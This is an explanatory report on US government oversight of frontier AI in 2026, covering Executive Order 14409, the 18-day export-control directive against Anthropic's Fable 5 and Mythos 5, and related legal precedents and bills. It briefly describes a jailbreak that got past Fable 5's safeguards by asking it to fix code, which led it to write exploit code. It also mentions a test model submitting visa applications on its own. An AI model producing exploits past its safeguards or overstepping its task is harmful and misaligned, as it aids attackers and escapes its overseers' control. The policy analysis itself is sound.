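President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, eight weeks after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The White House had abandoned an earlier draft in May. The final version invites developers to show the government their strongest models before release but does not require it. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used export controls, which are mandatory, and Anthropic withdrew two models worldwide within hours.

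### Executive Order 14409

The order, Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), picks out models by their skill in cyber operations. Section 3 requires agencies to develop a classified benchmark for that skill and set a threshold on it. A model that passes the threshold is a "covered frontier model". The NSA director makes this determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA, the Homeland Security agency that helps defend civilian networks. The director need not consult the Commerce Department, whose only role in section 3 is to advise, through NIST, while the Treasury, the NSA and CISA design the system.

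President Biden's 2023 order used a threshold of 10^26 operations, which any developer could calculate before training. The new benchmark more closely tracks the dangers that worry officials, but developers cannot run the classified tests themselves, and they learn the results only if agencies choose to share them.

Under the voluntary framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model under development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before "other trusted partners" receive it. Officials and the developer together choose these partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, which get the model early so they can find and repair weaknesses in their own systems. The order sets no minimum wait before public release.

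A designation does not oblige a developer to do anything. Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models, but that limit applies only to section 3. Section 5 preserves agencies' powers under other laws, and BIS already had the power to require export licences.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the framework could miss dangerous models if a major developer declined to take part, if the criteria were too narrow, or if 30 days proved too short. It adds that holding sensitive details of many models in federal systems could attract hackers. The order provided no new money. It put the Treasury in charge of a clearinghouse where agencies and companies would share newly found software flaws and coordinate repairs, but the Treasury had not specifically requested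 funds for one.

Three days after the order, the president directed defence and intelligence agencies, in a memorandum, to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their own staff. The NSA, which was reportedly already using Mythos, therefore judges products that it also wants to use, much as some governments license spyware that their own agencies buy. Its staff learn a great deal about the models by using them, but they also have a reason unrelated to safety to want early access.

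In June the administration also ordered CAISI to stop publishing its assessments. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, objected. CAISI could still test models, but people outside government could no longer compare its findings with officials' public statements. This mattered that month because officials and Anthropic disagreed about how dangerous a new model was.

### The directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

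On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards, including smaller AI systems, called classifiers, that block requests that look dangerous. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners for defensive work.

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way of phrasing requests that gets past Fable 5's safeguards (a jailbreak). One official told Axios that officials had tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. On the evening of Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, that required it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties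 but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report.

The letter covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, whose access the government had not restricted. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) announced the shutdown the same day.

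The administration considered the jailbreak very serious. David Sacks, the White House's former chief AI adviser, said it could make a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), a law professor's analysis, presents Sacks's account alongside the company's. Fox Business reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the more advanced model's full cyber abilities.

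Anthropic described something much smaller. The technique was to ask Fable to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. The model found several vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that eight other models could produce the same demonstration, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 and Anthropic's own much weaker Haiku 4.5.

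If that comparison is right, the letter kept foreigners from something they could easily get elsewhere. The Commerce Department's 2020 rule on satellite images had dropped most restrictions when similar images were available elsewhere. But Anthropic had a stake in the result, and it tested only the tasks in Amazon's report. Officials may have feared that the same trick would work on more dangerous requests, but they published no evidence that it did.

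Some observers suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic again. Officials reportedly had no plans to control rival models with similar cyber capabilities, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the letter as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel the company. But within two weeks, the government asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, and OpenAI agreed. The quarrel with the Pentagon may have made officials more willing to coerce Anthropic, but they were also concerned about powerful cyber models from its main competitor.

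### How the controls ended

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter. It exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The partners were American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. The letter did not cover Fable 5, so for a few days some users had access to Mythos 5 but nobody had access to Fable 5, the version with more safeguards.

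The department withdrew all the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes the announcement, in which Lutnick cited a BIS evaluation of the risks the models "now" presented. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also refused harmless programming requests more often. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

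Anthropic had also accepted conditions, which *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists from a letter that Reuters saw. The company agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for future models as well as for Mythos and Fable, the two models the letter covered. Lutnick said the department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

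Anthropic published a longer list of its own. It promised officials earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, together with the safeguards, so that they could test both. It would put its own technical staff beside the government's testers, set aside computing power for their research, and send officials its reports on attackers before publishing them. It also proposed that the industry score jailbreaks by four measures:

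- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort an attack then requires
- how easily someone could obtain the technique

Based on Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon jailbreak would score very low on the first measure. No such scale existed on 12 June, and Lutnick did not say in his letter how serious a jailbreak has to be before the department will act.

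Anthropic said officials should be able to block unsafe releases under a statute with a fair and transparent process. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, had argued much the same in an essay days before the letter arrived.

### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, which allowed lawyers to examine its reasoning. For the directive to be lawful, three claims had to be true:

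1. The models are technology or software that the export rules cover.
2. A foreign person who uses a model over the internet receives an export, or a "release", of that technology.
3. The provisions Lutnick cited allow a licence requirement for all foreign persons, whatever their country or purpose.

Export law covers information as well as goods, and model weights are a natural candidate for control because anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. But the letter named the models, not their weights. Mayer Brown believes Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. The statute defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter did not identify such an item. BIS had also abandoned its rule on weights in May 2025, so the usual list of controlled items had no entry for them.

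A control on weights alone would mainly have restricted Anthropic's foreign employees, since customers never receive the weights. Rozenshtein points out that this could have shut out some of the researchers best able to fix the jailbreak.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* suggests that Anthropic might also have relied on an exception for software already widely disseminated. That exception would fit an open-weight model better, because Anthropic's customers could use Fable but could not obtain a copy.

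The claim that use amounts to a release is the weakest of the three. Under the rules, releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country, which lawyers call a deemed export. A Fable user sees a question and an answer, not the weights, the architecture or the source code. In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, still on its website in June, BIS had taken the view that using software in the cloud is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred.

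In January, the House of Representatives had passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled technology. Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both see the bill as a sign that BIS lacked this power. The bill is weaker evidence than the advisory opinions, since legislators also pass bills to settle doubts about powers an agency may already have.

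Commerce's best answer may be that enough access to a model eventually gives away the technology through distillation, in which a rival sends the model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the replies. Anthropic itself had often complained that Chinese laboratories did this. *Harvard Law Review* replies by comparing models with ordinary programs. A skilled engineer can partly reconstruct a program's source code from its object code, the version a computer runs, yet the deemed-export rules exempt object code. *Harvard Law Review* sees no reason to treat the laborious copying of a model more strictly.

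Rozenshtein offers the government another argument, which treats the model's replies as exports. If an American engineer explains a controlled process to a foreign caller, the explanation can be an export, even though the engineer's training never leaves the country. Similarly, a reply to a foreign user with instructions for building a controlled hacking tool might count as technology. This argument is stronger but much narrower. It would justify blocking particular answers, but the directive also stopped a foreign student from asking Fable to correct an essay. To justify a ban on all use, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not separate controlled answers from harmless ones, which the parties disputed.

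Lutnick relied on two provisions to justify the breadth of the directive. The first, 15 C.F.R. 744.22, lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The directive also covered people with no apparent link to those services, such as a Canadian accountant. The second, 50 U.S.C. 4817, lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It supports the directive's breadth better because it is not tied to particular countries. However, it covers only exports and similar transfers, so it does not support the directive if using a model doesn't count as either.

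Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that BIS had regularly sent such letters to chip companies about sales to specific customers in China. A ban on every foreigner, however, was unprecedented. Officials could reasonably argue that a ban limited to China would have been easy to evade, because a Chinese intelligence officer can open an account from any country under any name. Mayer Brown also accepts that the models' reported abilities gave BIS a factual basis for fearing foreign military intelligence. But two weeks later Commerce exempted foreign employees of Anthropic and its partners, which suggests that it had not needed to ban every foreigner.

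Commerce would not have done much better with other statutes. The Treasury's sanctions law can apply to cloud services, as American sanctions on Russia already do. But Congress has barred its use against "informational materials", a term that might cover a model's replies. Executive Order 13873, the basis for the rules on Kaspersky and connected cars, was meant for foreign technology coming into the United States.

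Rozenshtein called the legal basis "plausible" on 15 June, a day before the letter became public. *Harvard Law Review* and Mayer Brown, which had access to the letter, were more doubtful. Commerce could probably control model weights and perhaps some replies. It withdrew the licence requirement for all foreign use before having to defend it, which would have been very difficult.

### The lawsuit and the hearing

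Legion LegalTech, a company that used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. It asked the court to cancel the directive and forbid its enforcement. Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its statutory authority, and that Fable and its replies were arguably informational materials.

Commerce withdrew the controls a week after the case was filed, so the government can argue that the court has nothing left to decide. A judge dismissed Daniel Bernstein's encryption case on similar grounds in 2003, after Commerce had relaxed its rules. Legion can reply that Lutnick expressly kept the option of restoring the controls. If the case ends without a ruling on the merits, officials can still cite the June letter as a precedent, and companies won't know whether a court would have upheld it.

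In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that no other department had reviewed the letter or had needed to. He explained that the State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications, but that BIS does not necessarily consult them on is-informed letters (S&P Global, 2026). Commerce could thus cut off access alone, while three other departments would normally also review a company's licence application.

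Kessler would not say whether Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House, as *The Wall Street Journal* had reported. He said the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks, not a phone call. Asked whether BIS had done the analysis, he said that was CAISI's job. Yet Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both its old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. The two accounts may be compatible, because strong safeguards on a very capable model can still leave some risk. The administration had stopped CAISI from publishing its work, so outsiders could not check what it had told BIS.

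Representative Ami Bera asked how the government would get the next developer to come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they did not follow the executive order's pathway. Under Section 3(c), the pathway creates no licensing requirement, but Kessler was warning developers that BIS might use the export rules against those that do not follow it.

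Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that BIS was making policy through private letters instead of rules that apply to everyone. Meanwhile, the bureau had added no names to its public Entity List for about nine months, the longest pause since 2008, according to the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank. A Republican member questioned whether Congress should fund more enforcement before examining the bureau's policies.

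### Reviews under an unpublished framework

The executive order gave agencies until 1 August to design the voluntary framework. They finalised it that month but still had not published it in September. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that by early October the Commerce Department was managing voluntary reviews, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had submitted their top models. So Commerce, which houses CAISI, had kept day-to-day management, although the NSA director controlled the designation. The NSA wanted access to all models, but the order does not guarantee this because each developer decides whether to take part.

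*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), an Axios report of 6 December, describes a tougher system than the order does. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slows them down, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". He compares this to a secret regulatory regime.

VandeHei does not name the models, identify his sources or explain what a rejection involved. A rejection could mean that officials forbade a release, or that a company changed its plans after an uncomfortable meeting with them. The claim is still credible, because the government had openly treated GPT-5.6 in a similar way in June. OpenAI said then that the model's limited release was a short-term step while it worked with officials on a repeatable process. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the process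 was not "optimal".

If VandeHei is right, the government has been getting the results of a licensing system without the legal duties of one. An agency that refuses a licence normally has to cite a statute, and the applicant may be able to appeal. A company that quietly agrees to delay a model receives no decision it can challenge. Planet Labs was in much the same position when it withheld pictures of the Middle East. Developers may prefer this arrangement to a public fight like Anthropic's, but the public cannot tell whether officials held a model back because it was dangerous, because the NSA wanted more time with it, or for some other reason.

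### The task force under the intelligence director

In late September, AI executives signed a voluntary accord at the White House that leaves them largely to police themselves. President Trump called it "morally binding". On 4 October he put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of a task force named the Super Intelligence Force. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists the other leaders as Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC, which enforces consumer protection law; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office.

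The group adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day period that ends in mid-February 2027. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the group commissioned a study from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biological and other dual-use risks, and the control of models. The study is broader than the executive order, under which only cyber skills are tested. Michael was to build a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The group's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The group's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late reports or poor corrective action, but the group discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting and announced no penalties.

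The members disagreed about how much oversight they wanted. Curi describes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles as quietly encouraging some oversight, and Sacks and Michael as wary of slowing development or protecting the largest companies from competition. The official responsible for incident reports was thus among those most sceptical of regulation. Kupor argued that fixed rules would soon become outdated, and that outside audits and direct reports to company boards carry serious consequences under securities law. He also suggested that the government might eventually divide AI regulation among several agencies.

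VandeHei thinks the NSA's hidden role "almost certainly" influenced the choice of Clayton, who oversees the intelligence agencies. He also argues that only the NSA has the skill and staff to test the best models and deal with a crisis in encryption. His argument is stronger for encryption, because the NSA has unmatched expertise in codes, than for model testing. Britain's civilian AI Security Institute has found vulnerabilities in the leading American models, so money and staff seem to matter more for testing than being part of an intelligence agency.

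### Code-breaking research

A much faster way to factor large numbers, or to solve similar problems, could be used to break much of the encryption on the internet. From the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google privately told the NSA and CAISI that their models were making much faster progress on such mathematics than they had expected. According to VandeHei, the companies had not broken the encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

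The administration asked the companies to pause, partly out of fear that China would steal the work and finish it. VandeHei could not establish whether all three complied. A Reuters story carried the next day by The Jerusalem Post, *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, reports that all three did, citing two unnamed sources. One said that Anthropic had held back since October, and both said that Google's research had practically stopped in November. Neither Anthropic nor Google replied to questions.

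The matter became public in the first week of December. On the 2nd, the NSA urged organisations to move at once to newer forms of encryption. Sabin (2026) reported in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* that the agency had warned of adversaries already collecting encrypted data to unlock once AI had advanced far enough. Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply in price, and Google and Mozilla sped up their own changes. On the 5th, OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement that their researchers had independently found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect the new standards designed to resist quantum computers. They were also restricting their customers' ability to look for such weaknesses.

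Reuters reported that the NSA was considering much stricter rules and had shown them to the companies. Under these rules, people in the AI industry would need government security clearances for sensitive cryptographic work, commercial users would find it harder to search for weaknesses, and the NSA would see any significant finding first. Reuters could not determine whether the rules would be formal requirements, how broadly they would apply or which agency would enforce them. Altman said on a podcast that the government was right to make such decisions because of its strong interest in encryption.

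The proposals go further than the 1981 arrangement, which required no clearances and let authors refuse the NSA's requests. They would cover the research itself as well as its publication. The public learned of them only through anonymous sources.

Voluntary restraint is in some ways easier in 2026 than it was under the 1981 scheme, which cryptography soon outgrew. A few organisations do most frontier AI work, so the NSA can quickly contact them all. But these companies also sell their models to large numbers of people, any of whom might ask a model for the same mathematics, and they have competitors in China whom the NSA cannot ask to stop.

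The case for a pause is strong while most systems still use the weaker encryption, because anyone can exploit a published attack and replacing encryption across the internet takes years. The December warning also went against the suspicion that the NSA would always keep a weakness to itself. A first look for the NSA is harder to accept, because its other mission is to read foreign communications. It could use a new method before telling the people whose messages were exposed, and after Dual_EC_DRBG outsiders have good reason to want more than its assurance that it won't. Even under a published rule, a civilian body such as NIST would need to see the finding at the same time.

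### An added layer with little law behind it

| Measure | Who controls it | Legal basis | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered frontier model designation | NSA director | Executive Order 14409 | None |
| Review before release | Commerce, with other agencies | Voluntary framework | None in law; Axios reports rejections in practice |
| Is-informed letter | BIS | Export-control statute and rules | Used once, for 18 days; legally doubtful for all foreign use |
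| Incident reports | Clayton's task force | Voluntary accord and task force charter | None |
| Pause on code-breaking research | NSA | None known | None; it rests on the companies' consent |

These measures fit the pattern in which security agencies add a layer of oversight. CAISI kept its testing work and the reviews remained in Commerce, so no agency transferred its authority to the NSA. The security agencies gained a say over models that CAISI had never been able to block. Formally, this is the weaker form of the pattern, like Team Telecom's advice to the FCC. Since June it has probably worked more like a veto, because developers have seen what a BIS letter can do.

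Parts of the system could still be split among agencies. The NSA director's designation covers only cyber capabilities, and there is no equivalent for biological or other risks. If Clayton's group follows Kupor's suggestion to divide regulation among agencies, each might get legal authority over one kind of danger. The leading bills in Congress, however, would put a single regulator in the Commerce Department.

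The cryptography rules would be a larger change than either. BIS has controlled the export of encryption products since 1996, but no agency has had general power over private research into breaking codes. Bobby Inman sought a similar power as NSA director, but Congress never took up his bill. If the NSA now made clearances compulsory, its authority would be new rather than transferred from a civil regulator.

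## Which instruments the precedents predict for frontier AI

The government based almost all of its 2026 frontier AI measures on powers it already had, and most of the earlier cases began the same way. The table shows the first instrument that security officials or Congress used in each case and how long it lasted. The table includes supercomputers because their export limits are the nearest precedent for a numerical threshold on AI.

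| Case | Trigger | First security instrument | Whom it bound | Time until relaxed or replaced | Why |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption research | Private work on ciphers | Patent secrecy order, 1978 | George Davida | 2 months | Protests; the material was already in print |
| Encryption exports | Mass-market software | 40-bit limit, 1992 | US software exporters | 8 years | Pressure from Congress; the Pentagon's need for secure software |
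| Supercomputers | Possible use in weapons design | Licence limit on speed, 1992 | US computer exporters | 2 years | Faster computers on the market |
| Satellite images | Private companies entering the market | Licence conditions, 1992 | US satellite companies | 28 years | Similar images from foreign sellers |
| Communications satellites | Advice to China after rocket failures | Act of Congress, 1998 | US makers of satellites and parts | 15 years | Lost sales; Defense and State stopped defending the rule |
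| Drones | Fear of spying through DJI products | Army ban on use, 2017 | Army units | 28 months, then a wider ban | Congress's objection to Chinese manufacture |
| Spyware | Hacking of journalists and embassy staff | Entity List, 2021 | Suppliers of US goods to named companies | Still in force | – |
| Personal data | Foreign purchases of Americans' data | Justice Department rule, 2025 | Almost any American seller | Still in force | – |
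| Connected cars | Fear of remote recording or sabotage | Commerce rule, 2025 | Carmakers and suppliers | Still in force | – |
| Home routers | Chinese hacking campaigns | FCC Covered List, 2026 | Makers of foreign-made routers | Exemptions within 4 months | No all-American router to buy instead |
| AI training | Fear of cyber and biological weapons | Compulsory reports, 2023 | Developers above 10^26 operations | 15 months | A new president |
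| AI models in use | A jailbreak of Fable 5 | Is-informed letter, 2026 | Anthropic | 18 days | A new safeguard and promises to officials |

Davida and Anthropic both got relief from government orders within weeks. Both had vocal supporters, and officials could cancel the orders without Congress. The satellite controls lasted 15 years, largely because only a new statute could undo them. NSO, a foreign company, has been on the Entity List for five years, although no statute requires it. An emergency order against an American AI developer will therefore probably be short, while one against a Chinese developer could last for years. The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk is an exception to this pattern, since part of it was still in force more than eight months later.

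### Predictions and their exceptions

If officials see an urgent threat and an existing statute comes close to covering it, they will probably stretch the statute before they ask for a new one. The State Department applied arms-export rules to software, and Commerce applied export rules to the use of a chatbot. The clearest exception is the 1998 satellite law, which Congress passed within months of the scandal. Legislators partly blamed the executive branch, which had cleared some of the advice to China. Congress might similarly move faster than the agencies after a disaster involving an AI model that government reviewers had approved.

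Voluntary schemes most influence companies that want government contracts. Planet Labs, which depended increasingly on defence work, withheld its satellite images on request. The law firm Ropes & Gray expects Executive Order 14409 to have a similar effect, because voluntary frameworks that many companies join tend to become a standard of care. It compares the order to California's certification scheme for AI vendors, which formally covers only companies that sell to the state but can set expectations for the whole market.

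The hardening seems to have begun. By October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described the administration's unpublished framework as a "de facto" licensing system. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's Super Intelligence Force has since told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, although it has no known legal power to require this.

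But Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms and accepted the loss of its contracts. Frontier developers sell mostly to businesses and the public, so losing federal work hurts them less than it would hurt Planet. Agencies don't always need contracts to get cooperation, either. Cryptographers sent the NSA their papers in the early 1980s with no prospect of selling it anything.

Controls on American products also tend to weaken once foreign suppliers sell the same thing, as happened with encryption and satellite images. Communications satellites were an exception, because Congress took more than a decade to relax the controls even though European manufacturers offered alternatives from the start. Foreign competition seems to matter only once officials accept that the foreign product is a real substitute, and they did not publicly accept this in the case of Fable 5.

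### The legal powers available

BIS acts under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Of the available powers, this has worked fastest on AI, since a single letter took two models offline in an evening. But it requires an export, so an American company that serves only Americans and employs only Americans on the work is largely out of reach. Bullock and colleagues add that the rules generally exempt published software, so BIS would struggle to restrict an open-weight model that anyone can download. Congress has some means of checking how BIS uses the Act. In November 2026 a committee chairman invoked the Act to publish information about licence applications for AI chips bound for China, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026).

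The Defense Production Act applies to domestic companies, and President Biden's reporting rule appears to have relied on its section 705. The Bureau of Industry and Security had mostly used that section for one-off surveys. Requiring continuous reports from AI developers was therefore new, though Bullock and colleagues thought the public arguments that it was illegal were weak.

Title I of the Act could go further. It lets the president put government orders ahead of others and allocate scarce materials. In theory, officials could reserve chips for developers that met safety conditions. But no president has used the allocation power since the Cold War, and during the Covid-19 pandemic officials used Title I to speed up production of masks and ventilators, not to restrict supply.

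Section 708 may suit AI better. It protects competitors from antitrust suits when they carry out a voluntary agreement that the president has approved. Bullock and colleagues suggest that laboratories could use it to agree on how fast to increase the size of their training runs. Section 708 could also have provided a legal basis for the 2026 pause on code-breaking research.

The Act's main weakness is that most of it keeps expiring. In 1953 Congress dropped four of its seven titles, including the power to requisition property. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, Congress has renewed the rest at least 53 times, but it let them lapse in October and November 2025. Agencies cannot issue new priority contracts during such a lapse, according to the law firm Haynes Boone. The next long extension ran only to 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's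 *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026), and a bill proposed extending the Act for five more years. A duty to report training runs would rest on a provision that expires, unlike Section 708, which is one of the few permanent ones.

Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, the president can declare an emergency over a threat from abroad and then block transactions in which a foreigner has an interest. The rules on Kaspersky, connected cars and bulk personal data all rest on this act. It would suit a ban on a Chinese company's AI service, but not an order to an American developer about its American customers. An older law, section 606(c) of the Communications Act, lets the president seize or shut down electronic devices, which might include servers, in a national emergency. Bullock and colleagues thought this power was unlikely to be used.

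The government can use purchasing rules without an emergency. An agency can write safety conditions into a contract, and perhaps into a research grant, but a company can avoid them by declining the money. Bullock and colleagues concluded that all these powers combined could not support a comprehensive licensing system, which would require a new statute.

### What happened to the supercomputer threshold

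A rule on frontier AI has to define which models it covers. California's law and Biden's order both set the threshold at 10^26 training operations. The United States had tried a numerical threshold before, on exports of fast computers, which can help design nuclear weapons and break codes. Officials measured a computer's speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) and required an export licence above a set level.

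| Date | Licence limit, in MTOPS | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | |
| 1994 | 1,500 | 7.7 times |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 4.7 times |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 1.8 times |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 1.6 times |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 1.4 times |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 3.0 times |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 2.2 times |

From 1996 the limits varied by country, and the table gives those for civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia. Most of the values come from *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006). The limit rose almost a thousandfold in ten years, doubling about once a year.

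Officials raised the limit to keep up with the computers on the market. The 2002 limit matched the speed of a popular server with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors. By 2004 an ordinary new desktop ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, at least 30 times the speed that had defined a supercomputer in 1992. Military needs did not grow as fast. Engineers had designed the F-22, then America's most advanced fighter, on a computer of 958 MTOPS, so by 1994 the limit no longer covered a computer powerful enough for that work.

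GAO, Congress's auditor, found in 1998 that, except for nuclear weapons, the government had not worked out how countries of concern might use high-performance computers for defence, or what speeds they would need. When the government raised the export limit on computer speed again in 2002, GAO noted that the official justification focused on how easily people could buy such machines. Buyers could also link many computers, each below the limit, into one powerful cluster. A 1995 study for the Commerce and Defense departments had already called MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second), the measure used to set the limit, a poor one.

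The MTOPS measure survived for another decade, partly because Congress had written it into law. A 1997 act required exporters to give notice of sales above 2,000 MTOPS to countries such as China, and delayed any increase in that threshold until six months after the president reported it to Congress. In January 2001 President Clinton said he favoured ending the controls but kept them because of the act. In 2003 the House voted 217 to 207 against repealing those provisions. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) records that the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed on a new measure in December 2005 and that the United States had adopted it by the following June.

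A threshold of 10^26 operations avoids the problem of clusters because it counts the total computing used in training, however many machines share the work. But it still becomes outdated as training runs grow. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2024 that the computing used to train leading models was increasing by a factor of four to five each year. At the lower rate, it would rise from GPT-4's 2 × 10^25 operations to 10^26 in about 14 months. By Epoch's estimate, xAI's Grok 3 passed the threshold in February 2025, about 16 months after Biden's order.

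Training methods also improve. Epoch's researchers estimated, with a wide margin of error, that the computing needed for a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. On that trend, the operations needed after *t* months to match a model that took 10^26 at the start are

10^26 × 2^(−*t*/8)

After two years, training an equally capable model takes 1.25 × 10^25 operations, an eighth of the original figure, so a developer could build one without having to report it. Meanwhile, cheaper computing brings more companies above the threshold with models that are no longer exceptional. Raising the threshold, as officials kept doing with MTOPS, helps only these companies. The supercomputer industry lobbied for higher limits, and AI companies would have the same incentive.

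Legislators have added revenue tests to spare small companies. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that an early federal draft covered only developers with revenue above $50 million, whereas the state laws use revenue only to decide which large developers have heavier duties. A revenue test would miss a small company with a very capable model. The NSA's classified benchmark avoids both problems, but someone still has to decide how capable a model must be to count as dangerous, a step GAO found missing in 1998.

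### Where AI differs

Anthropic could switch Fable 5 off because the model ran on servers the company controlled, whereas Phil Zimmermann could not have recalled PGP because its users had their own copies. Ukraine's brief loss of satellite images in 2025 is therefore a better precedent for hosted models than PGP. Officials may be more willing to cut off access when they can easily restore it.

The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, counts roughly five frontier laboratories and suggests that, with so few, government testing could be faster and more independent than building an industry of private assessors. It also warns that a compulsory review before release would be only as effective as CAISI's capacity allows. The small number of laboratories strengthens the precedent of the 2001 Ikonos purchase, a method that worked only while there was one seller.

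Open-weight models spread as encryption software did, so the 40-bit limit on encryption exports is a better guide for them. In the simulated attack of July 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3 was still well behind the leading American models. While such a gap lasts, restricting the best hosted models can delay the spread of their capabilities, and officials expected only delay from encryption controls. The 2020 rule on satellite images suggests that officials will eventually lift the restrictions if the gap closes.

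If Chinese models follow the same path as Chinese drones, bans on official use will come before wider ones. In early 2025 the US Navy told its personnel not to use DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot. The wider bans would be harder to copy, because a drone needs FCC authorisation before a shop can sell it, while model weights can be downloaded without anyone's authorisation.

### The bills in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three serious proposals on frontier AI. According to Hashim and colleagues, all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and give the government power to block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

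Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive bill and sets no binding federal safety standards. Its July version would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that praised the bill. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. Both bills would leave testing to independent organisations.

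The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, goes furthest. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before internal use or release. The Commerce secretary could block a release, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. CAISI could limit how fast a company's models gained capabilities and require a set level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would let it ban fully automated AI research. Violations would carry civil penalties, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

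The secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress passed the act in early 2027, those provisions would take effect in the second half of 2028. Until then, officials would still depend on export letters and voluntary reviews for most purposes.

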